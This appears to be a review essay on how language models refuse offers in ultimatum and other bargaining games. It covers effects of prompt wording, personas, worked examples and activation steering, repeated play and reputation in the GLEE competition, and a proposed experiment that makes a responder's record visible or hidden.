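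Self-interest poorly explains why people refuse unfair offers while training an AI that will later respond to their own proposals. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained such an AI. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They still refused unfair offers, which the researchers attribute to intuition rather than deliberate calculation.

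A program that copied choices like those in the 2023 experiments would refuse more low offers than people normally do. Most chatbots do the opposite, but they learn mainly from text and ratings, and few are likely to have trained on recorded ultimatum games. The effect matters more for a bargaining program whose developer collects human decisions to train it and tells the players so. The developer could measure the distortion by telling only a random half of the players about the training and comparing the lowest offers the two groups accept.

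## Effects of prompt wording, personas and answer format

People refused more offers once Treiman and colleagues told them that their answers would train an AI. Prompt wording also affects models, and the same model can refuse more or less often than people depending on who wrote the prompt. When Kitadai and colleagues tested GPT-4 without examples, it was more likely than students to refuse offers just below half. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, had GPT-4 respond to offers out of $10, 50 times per offer, and it refused less often than people. GPT-3.5 rarely advised a refusal in the study of its advice, but it refused more often than people as a player in Zakazov and colleagues' experiment. The studies also used different model versions and human samples, so wording may not fully explain these differences.

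### Naming the game and stating a goal

Naming the ultimatum game in a prompt may lead a model to repeat the textbook finding that people refuse low offers. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 a prompt headed with the game's name, followed by a description of an economic experiment. They used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features were active. The top three concerned payoffs in social settings, game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers, and the top ten included a feature for descriptions of research procedures. The model had evidently encoded that the prompt described an experiment, but every condition included the game's name, so the study cannot show how many refusals the name caused.

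If a prompt tells a responder to maximise its payoff in a one-shot game, the responder should accept any positive offer. Acceptance then shows only that it follows instructions, so a refusal would be more informative. *Sparks of Rationality* included such an instruction in only some versions of its prompt, so a refusal rate averaged over all versions would combine two different tasks.

A model may also follow a goal that is missing from its own instructions. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which GPT-4o, playing a selfless responder, is offered the entire $10. It accepts on the grounds that the rules require it to maximise its own share, although only the proposer's instructions contained that goal.

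### Greedy, fair and selfless responders

Yadav and colleagues gave each player one of three personas, which they call prosocial beliefs. The prompt defined a greedy person as selfish, a fair one as willing to share equally, and a selfless one as willing to give everything away. Players had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10, and each refusal before the fifth round led to a new offer. Players lost no money by waiting, so only a refusal in the fifth round left both with nothing, as any refusal does in the ultimatum game.

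Each model also played under five reasoning conditions. It answered directly, thought step by step, or described the beliefs, desires and intentions of itself, the other player, or both. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of Llama, each played ten games for every combination of personas and reasoning condition, for a total of 2,700 games.

To measure agreement with people, the researchers set an expected share for each persona. A greedy responder should accept 60% or more, a fair one 50%, and a selfless one 40% or less. For accepted offers, the score is the difference in dollars between the offer and the expected share, so a greedy responder who takes $5 scores 1 and a perfect match scores 0. For refused offers, a larger difference is better, because the responder turned down an offer far from the expected share.

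The researchers set these expectations using their own judgement, informed by earlier experiments, and they fit human behaviour poorly. Most people accept $4, but a model playing a fair responder is counted as deviating if it does. A greedy person would take $1 in a one-shot game, and holding out for $6 makes sense only because a refusal brings another offer. The score therefore measures how well a model follows the researchers' definition of the role more than how closely it resembles people.

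Persona affected how far accepted shares were from the expected range more than reasoning method did. Selfless responders accepted shares about $0.74 further from that range than fair responders did, and a stricter analysis that allowed for similarities among games played under the same conditions gave almost the same figure. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, describing both players' minds brought accepted shares about $0.25 closer to the range, while answering directly moved them $0.26 further away. Neither of these two differences was significant in the stricter analysis.

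Yadav and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with newer models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 when it answered directly, with ten games per row. The average refused offer can be calculated from the published scores.

| Proposer | Responder | Average rounds | Average refused offer | Final share for responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Fair | 5.0 | $2.50 | $5 |
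| Greedy | Greedy | 5.0 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Greedy | Selfless | 1.0 | no refusals | $1 |
| Selfless | Fair | 4.6 | $10 | $10 |
| Selfless | Greedy | 1.0 | no refusals | $10 |
| Selfless | Selfless | 5.0 | $10 | $10 |

Changing one word in the responder's instructions cut refusals of a greedy proposer's offers from four per game to none. "Fair" and "greedy" produced the same behaviour. In the last row, the selfless responder turned down an offer of all $10 four times and accepted only in the fifth round, when another refusal would have left both players with nothing. Those refusals come from the persona, since a dislike of low offers cannot explain turning down the full amount.

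Yadav and colleagues' scores show that the greedy proposers in the first two rows opened by demanding at least 70%, as instructed. The splits became even only after the responder had refused four times. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless interpret the even splits as a failure of the greedy persona, and suspect that training for cooperation caused it.

They also tested whether incidental wording mattered by having another model rephrase the instructions without changing the task. In games between GPT-4o players with a greedy proposer, the share of games ending in a deal changed by at most 2 percentage points, and the proposer's earnings changed by about 6% of the money at stake. Rephrasing the instructions therefore had a much smaller effect than changing the persona, at least for this model and type of proposer.

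### Dark personalities

A persona can also leave responders' choices almost unchanged. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *When artificial minds negotiate*, based five personas on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of the tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. The personas ranged from someone who puts fairness before personal gain to someone who ruthlessly exploits others. They gave these personas to 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. Proposers chose between splitting €40 evenly and keeping €32. Responders always received the €8 offer.

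Model proposers made the even offer 91% of the time with the mildest description and 17% with the darkest. Model responders accepted €8 about 80% of the time whichever description they had, close to the 81% average for the 2,087 people in the comparison sample. Among people, however, acceptance varied with personality. The direction of that effect is unclear, because the paper reports that people with darker personalities accepted more often but gives an odds ratio of 0.40, which would mean that they accepted less often. The models show no clear trend in either direction.

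One reason may be that the responders saw only one offer. A description that lowered a model's threshold from 15% to 5% would not change its response to an offer of 20%. Zakazov and colleagues varied both the offer and the personality, using nine levels each of agreeableness and openness to experience, and found that acceptance changed with personality. More agreeable responders accepted more often, as more agreeable people do. But in all seven models, more open responders refused more often, although openness in people is associated with accepting unfair offers. In every model except GPT-4, raising a trait by one level also sometimes shifted acceptance against the overall trend. Researchers therefore can't assume that a trait assigned to a model will affect refusals as it does in people.

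In Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, responders given different personas wrote differently about fairness but accepted offers about equally often. The prompt asked for the decision before the justification, and a language model produces text in order, so the justification could not have influenced the decision. Anyone who read only the justifications would wrongly conclude that the personas had changed how the models respond to unfair offers.

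More specific personas can introduce refusals that a model would not otherwise make. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino built personas from Econographics, a dataset of people's measured economic traits, in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025). Without these personas, responders tended to accept any offer that paid them something. With them, the distance between GPT-4o's responses and people's fell from 0.289 to 0.090, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The personas are useful for simulating people, but the refusals they produce are weak evidence of how GPT-4o behaves by default.

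### Examples and direct steering

Fan and colleagues compared several ways of changing how Llama 3.3 responds to offers. The model received offers of a share of 100 tokens and had to choose "Accept" or "Reject", with 40 simulated players in each condition. The table gives the approximate offer at which it began to accept.

| Condition | Acceptance begins at |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | just above 30 |
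| Altruistic persona | 10, the lowest offer tested |
| Six worked examples, all refusals | 40 |
| Six worked examples, all acceptances | 10 |
| Steering with a probe | 30 to 60, depending on strength |

The examples used different offers from those in the test. Replacing refusals with acceptances lowered the threshold by about 30 tokens, and mixtures of the two gave thresholds in between. Because every example included reasoning, the change must be due to the decisions and the arguments for them, not to the presence of reasoning alone. Even after six examples of refusal, the model accepted offers of half.

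The altruistic persona made the model accept a smaller share, as expected, but Zhang and colleagues' internal change to Llama 3.1 made it demand a larger one.

Steering changes the model's internal activity and leaves the prompt alone. Fan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity in one layer of the model and predicts whether it will accept. The classifier's weights define a direction, w, in that activity. While the model was writing its answer, the researchers added a multiple of this direction:

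new activity = old activity + λw

Adjusting λ could set the threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60 tokens. The same prompt wording can therefore produce very different thresholds, depending on the model's state. This doesn't show what normally sets the threshold, because the researchers chose λ to produce the thresholds they wanted.

It is also doubtful that Fan and colleagues' probe measures altruism. They labelled every acceptance altruistic and every refusal not altruistic, so the probe may have learned only to detect what precedes the word "Accept". Its average score also rose as they steered the model towards higher thresholds, whereas a measure of willingness to accept should have fallen. A better check would be to ask the model whether it wants to turn the offer down. If the probe detects an attitude to the offer, steering should then change "yes" to "no" in the right cases.

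The altruistic persona greatly lowered the threshold but barely changed which internal features were most active. When the researchers directly boosted a feature for selfless behaviour, that feature became the most active. Prompting and steering may therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Fan and colleagues conclude that steering has only a small advantage over good prompting in this game. In a gambling task, however, steering could make the model take more risks, while worked examples could not.

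### A stated minimum and an answer to an offer

The minimum offer a model says it would accept can differ considerably from what it accepts when given an offer. When Araujo and Uhlig asked Llama 3.3 for its minimum, it named 10% of the sum on average, but Fan and colleagues found that the same model refused offers of up to about 30%. The prompts also differed in the sums, the description of the other player and where the reasoning appeared, so the answer format may explain only part of the gap.

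A model can also accept less than the minimum it states. Suppose it names $3 out of $10 as its minimum but accepts $2 when offered it. An experimenter who asked only for the minimum would record a refusal of $2, while one who made the offer would record an acceptance.

A responder can reasonably name a $3 minimum and then accept $2. If the proposer might learn the minimum, naming $3 is a threat that could bring a better offer. Once the $2 offer has arrived, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would cost the responder $2. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats. If the responder is told in the prompt that the proposer will never see the minimum, naming $3 can't serve as a threat, and a responder who wants only money should name the smallest positive amount.

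When asked for the minimum offer it would accept, a model may also give half or a round figure because these are common in text about dividing money, and not because it would reject anything lower. Even people, who understand the question, were less willing to accept offers under the strategy method in Oosterbeek and colleagues' analysis.

A model's average stated minimum can seem to contradict its responses to specific offers even when the two are consistent. If a model names a minimum of 10% in seven conversations out of ten and 80% in the other three, its average minimum is 31%, but it would still accept an offer of 20% in those seven conversations. It is fairer to compare the proportion of stated minimums at or below an offer with the proportion of times the model accepts that offer. If the two proportions differ and the rest of the prompt is unchanged, the answer format is responsible.

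Limiting the possible answers can also change a model's decisions. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models in several economic games, including the ultimatum game. Replacing an open question with a list of options significantly changed each model's answers in about half of the games. Yadav and colleagues' responders had to label each decision from a list, with options such as accepting a fair offer or rejecting an unfavourable one. Unlike a plain choice between accepting and refusing, these labels direct the responder to judge the offer's fairness.

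Wang and colleagues also found that personas changed the models' preferences but not how consistent their choices were. They measured consistency in a separate test, in which models divided points at 25 different exchange rates, and it was about the same for every persona. A model's preferences may therefore come from the prompt even if it behaves consistently throughout an experiment.

### When to call a refusal a prompt artifact

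People's refusals also depend on context. For example, people refuse more low offers when they are sad or when there is a visible record of their choices. So sensitivity to framing doesn't show that models' refusals are mere artifacts.

A refusal is an artifact of the prompt if it appears or disappears when the prompt changes in a way that gives the responder no reason to act differently, while the offer, the payoffs and the available information stay the same. Such changes include listing "Reject" before "Accept", paraphrasing the prompt and removing the game's name. Letting future proposers see the responder's past decisions does give it a reason to refuse, since refusing can then bring better offers.

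To check whether refusals depend on wording, an experimenter could write ten equivalent prompts and test each with several offers. If a model refuses an offer of 20% of the sum in 70% of conversations under one wording but in only 5% under the other nine, its refusals come from that wording. If it refuses that offer in 60% to 75% of conversations under all ten wordings, and refuses an offer of 40% in fewer than 10%, the size of the offer is a good explanation for the refusals and the wording is a poor one. The test should cover more than one offer because a model that refuses everything would also show the same refusal rate under every wording.

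Consistent refusals across paraphrases don't establish a model's own tendencies when every version of the prompt contains the same persona. A model told that it is a fair person who shares equally may refuse $2 however the rest of the prompt is worded. Because the persona instructs the model to be fair, the refusal is evidence of the model's own tendencies only if it also occurs without the persona.

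No published experiment here applies the full test to responders. Yadav and colleagues' rewording check comes closest, but every version kept the personas. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt text lowered Llama 3.3's threshold from 40 tokens to 10 or less, so any single figure for it depends heavily on the prompt. The model's tendency to refuse small offers more readily than large ones depends less on the prompt, since it persisted even when all six examples were refusals.

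## Language models in repeated bargaining

A language model has a reason to refuse low offers if it will meet the same proposer again, or if later proposers can see its answers. It has no such reason in a one-shot game. It is hard to tell from existing studies whether models act on this reason, because "repeated bargaining" can mean three situations with different incentives.

A responder may play several separate ultimatum games with one partner, each over a new sum. Refusing an offer then forfeits that round's money, and the responder can gain from it only if the partner offers more later. With changing partners and a public record, a refusal costs just as much, but any benefit comes from proposers the responder has not yet met. The rounds may also belong to a single negotiation over one sum, as in the games of Yadav and colleagues. An early refusal in those games cost nothing, so it is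 poor evidence of an effort to build a reputation for toughness.

Some arithmetic shows how much a reputation can be worth. Suppose a responder divides $10 with one proposer after another, and m proposers are still to come. They offer $4 to a responder who has never accepted less, and otherwise offer the lowest amount the responder has accepted. Accepting an offer of s earns s now and s from each later proposer, or (m + 1)s in total. Refusing earns nothing now and 4m later, so it is better when

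s < 4m/(m + 1)

The responder should refuse anything below $3.60 when nine proposers are still to come, below $3.20 when four are, and below $2 when one is. In the last game, it should accept any positive offer. A responder that refuses only to protect its reputation should therefore reject low offers for most of the series and start accepting them near the end.

This assumes that proposers believe the record, which they may have no reason to do. Reinhard Selten described the problem in 1978 with a chain store that faces a series of potential competitors and loses money whenever it fights one. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, who can therefore ignore its earlier fights. Fighting the second-to-last then achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) describes the solution economists found in 1982. If competitors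 think there is a small chance that the chain is tough, an ordinary chain will fight early on to encourage that belief, and its incentive to do so is strongest when many competitors remain.

According to the paper, this incentive weakens when competitors also receive independent information about the chain. This may often happen with language models, since a proposer who knows which public model it faces could ask another copy what it would accept.

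### Five and ten rounds with one partner

In *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, Sreedhar and Chilton (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate five ultimatum games in a row, each over $1. In one setup, a single model wrote strategies for both players and then narrated the games. In the other, the proposer and responder were separate agents. The researchers told each player to be fair or greedy and ran every pairing ten times.

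Some responders planned to lower their minimum acceptable offer at the end. One fair responder would refuse less than $0.40, but would consider lowering this minimum to $0.30 if no offer had reached $0.40 by the final round. A greedy responder also started with a minimum of $0.40 and planned to lower it to $0.15 in the last round, because some gain was better than none.

Refusing an offer could also earn the responder more money overall. One greedy proposer's plan was to start at about $0.10 and raise its offer by about $0.05 after each refusal. If it kept its offer unchanged after an acceptance, refusing $0.10 in the first round would lose $0.10 but add $0.05 in each of the next four rounds, for a net gain of $0.10. Refusing $0.10 in the fourth round would add $0.05 in only the one remaining round, for a net loss of $0.05.

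These plans fit a concern for later offers, but the experiment had no one-shot version for comparison, so it cannot show that repetition made the responders tougher. The researchers judged the simulations by how they expected people to play, which included responders lowering their thresholds after repeated refusals. By this standard, 87.5% of simulations with separate GPT-4 agents were human-like, compared with 50% when one GPT-4 wrote both parts. The standard is questionable because it required greedy responders to reject an even split, which people rarely do.

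In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had 300 pairs play ten rounds. They also ran a single-round game, in which the average offer was 41% of the sum. In the repeated game, the average offer started at 40% and fell to 27% by the tenth round. Proposers therefore did not open with higher offers in the repeated game, where responders had more reason to refuse low ones. The refusal rate rose to 19% in round seven and then dropped to about 2% by the end.

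The late drop is consistent with responders refusing to build a reputation, since a refusal in the last round cannot improve any later offer. But it could also occur with constant thresholds, if proposers gradually learned what their partners would accept. Suppose half of the responders accept 20% or more and the other half accept 33% or more. Once each proposer offers exactly its partner's threshold, the average offer is 26.5% and nobody refuses. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by inserting the same low offer into an early round, the last round and a single-round game, and comparing refusal rates.

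*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in the trust game when it was repeated, while Bard did not.

*CoopEval* (2026) compared repetition with reputation in several social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. Repeated play with the same partner sustained cooperation significantly better than a reputation visible to new partners. In both cases, the models often justified their choices by mentioning trust or their influence on others. Yet reputation tended to work better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what one would expect from agents that cooperate for future rewards. These results may not carry over to the ultimatum game, where a responder builds a reputation by rejecting offers, which leaves both players with nothing.

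### The GLEE competition

The largest set of repeated bargaining games between AI agents comes from a competition based on GLEE, a benchmark of economic games played in natural language. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) defines its bargaining game as alternating offers with discounting, in which both players get nothing if they never agree. In the August 2026 competition, entrants' agents played thousands of games against a shared pool of other agents and people.

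For *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) entered five agents in the final week and found that opponents quickly became harder to satisfy. Over 18 hours, the share of the agents' near-equal offers that the same named opponents accepted fell from 45% to 33%. Predictions of acceptance worked best when an observation's weight halved every four hours, so an 18-hour-old observation counted for only about 4% as much as a new one.

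One of their bargaining models failed because of this change. To decide whether to accept an offer, an agent has to estimate what it would get by refusing and continuing to bargain. Galat and Rizoiu tried a new estimate that depended on the offer being refused, but they had collected its data while the pool was hardening. They concluded that these data made refusing look less valuable than it was, so the agent asked for too little and accepted offers it should have refused. For example, if continuing is worth 46% of the sum but an agent estimates 42%, it will accept an offer of 43% and lose three percentage points.

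In a randomized comparison of about 2,260 games, the new model scored about two percentile points lower than the old one, and the researchers retired the new model. An agent that accepts offers too readily may be slow to correct this fault because it rarely observes what happens after a refusal.

The hardening may have come from changes to the agents' programs, which can happen while their names stay the same. This is a simpler explanation than agents building reputations for toughness. The entry that finished first, described in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), used GPT-5.5 to revise its strategies between games. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) describe an agent with hand-written rules. They checked its results every few hours and made changes as they went.

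The scoring could also make agents tougher. It ranked each payoff against those of other players in the same role and type of game, so an agent had to earn more to keep its rank as others improved. Developers who noticed this would raise their agents' demands even if opponents didn't remember past refusals.

Few agents had much chance to build a personal reputation. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, reports that players learned their opponent's identity in only about half of games and typically met the same opponent once or twice. The exceptions were among the busiest entrants, such as Srivastava and Aqlan's main agent, which played 117,280 games. It used special rules for a named opponent after 25 meetings, so a frequent opponent could in principle have influenced its later offers.

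Their data also show that opponents responded to how much they lost by waiting, which affects whether refusing is worthwhile within a single game. Of 19,454 opponents that both accepted and refused offers, 93.1% behaved consistently with one threshold for the whole game. In one common type of game, the estimated median threshold was 28% for opponents with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 51% for those that lost nothing by waiting. Bargaining theory predicts a much larger difference in the same direction. With no deadline and a proposer whose discount factor is 0.95, Rubinstein's solution gives these opponents about 17% and 100%, respectively.

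Refusing offers helped the agent itself only when delay reduced payoffs only slightly. Srivastava and Aqlan had programmed it to turn down early offers below what a typical player earned. This worked when its discount factor was at least 0.97, but the agent lost 18 to 31 percentile points in games with a factor of 0.90 to 0.95. They then limited the rule to patient players.

Researchers could still use the competition to study reputation by freezing an agent's program and comparing the games it plays under its own name with those it plays anonymously. If reputation influences its refusals, the agent should refuse the same offer more often when the opponent can recognise it later, provided the discount factors are also the same.

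### Trades among people, language models and Bayesian agents

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and custom Bayesian agents, which update their estimates of what others want after every decision. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, with nine proposals in total. If both other players accept, the program picks one of them at random for the trade.

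The table gives average results for the three-colour version. The proposer's gain from a refused trade is what the proposer would have gained if someone had accepted it.

| Players | Proposer's gain, accepted trades | Proposer's gain, refused trades | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted | Chips offered per chip requested, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
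| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

In every group, refused trades offered fewer chips for each one requested than accepted ones did. People and GPT-4o achieved similar total gains, 59% and 62% of the maximum, compared with 80% for the Bayesian agents. GPT-4o made generous proposals that other copies usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

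Each language model played only against copies of itself, so it received mostly generous offers. The models' high acceptance rate therefore does not show that they would accept poor ones. Their instructions also stated how much each trade would change their wealth, which made profitable trades easy to recognise. Testing GPT-4o on the trades that the Bayesian agents proposed would show more about which offers it refuses.

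A responder loses less by refusing here than in the ultimatum game, because players keep their chips. Refusing can also mislead others about how much a player values those chips. Suppose a responder values blue chips at $0.30 each and a Bayesian agent offers four green chips, worth $2.00 in total, for five blue ones. Accepting would gain the responder $0.50. If the responder refuses, the agent concludes that a blue chip must be worth at least $0.40 to the responder. If the other player has not already taken the first trade, the agent may then offer five green chips, which would double the responder's gain.

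The Bayesian agents never refuse for this reason, because they are programmed to accept any immediately profitable trade. People and language models might, but Qian and colleagues did not try to distinguish refusals meant as signals from mistakes. They also did not test reputation across games, since people played twice without knowing whether their partners were the same.

### A test with visible and hidden records

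A direct test would keep the offers fixed and change only whether future proposers can see the responder's record. Fehr and Fischbacher ran a similar comparison with people, who demanded more when their records were visible. No published study appears to have made this comparison with language models in the ultimatum game.

The closest study is *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), in which language models play a trust game with or without a public log that all future agents can read. Players write the log's messages about each other, so it may be inaccurate. When there is a log, the instructions also warn that these messages may affect how others treat the agent later. That warning alone could change an agent's behaviour, without the agent working out for itself what a reputation is worth.

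When one model plays both roles and always offers half, its responses to lower offers remain unknown. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, therefore gave twelve open models the same nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with 20 games for each. In a second version, a responder received 40 points for refusing, so it should have turned down any offer below 40.

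Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for reasoning, set its threshold correctly. Qwen3-14B correctly raised its threshold, from 25 points to 33, but Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better. A model should pass this check before a visible-record test, because one that doesn't respond to an immediate reward for refusing is unlikely to refuse for the sake of later offers.

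The test could have two stages. In the first, the responder answers the nine fixed offers in random order, each from a different proposer. In the second, nine new proposers choose their own offers. They see the responder's earlier answers in one condition but not in the other. The responder knows in advance which condition applies, and its earnings from both stages count. Only the first stage measures the threshold, because in the second a tough responder could appear more accepting just because proposers offer it more.

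In a third condition, an observer who never makes an offer sees the record. This would show whether models respond to the mere mention of a record. The explanations for refusals predict different changes in the threshold, compared with the hidden record:

| Explanation | Future proposers see the record | Only an observer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated reputation for toughness | rises | no change |
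| Errors that cost little | no change | no change |
| Fixed dislike of unequal payoffs | no change | no change |
| Training that rewards each negotiation separately | no change | no change |
| Training that rewards total earnings, with visible records | rises | no change |
| Imitation of people | rises, perhaps by about 10% of the sum | may rise slightly |
| Prompt wording | depends on the phrasing | depends on the phrasing |

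The experimenter should paraphrase the sentence about the record to check for effects of wording, and run more than Bin Tareaf's 20 games per offer. If models refuse an offer of 20 points 40% of the time with hidden records and 55% with visible ones, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 170 conversations per condition.

A higher threshold with visible records could still come from either calculation or imitation. One way to check is to vary the number of future proposers. In the $10 example, a calculating responder should refuse offers of up to $3.60 when nine proposers are still to come, but only up to $2 when one is.

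A stronger check would make refusing offers unprofitable. The experimenter could tell the responder that future proposers will see its record and avoid anyone who has refused an offer. A responder that works out the consequences should then accept more offers than it does when its record is hidden, while one that only repeats the familiar human result should still refuse more.
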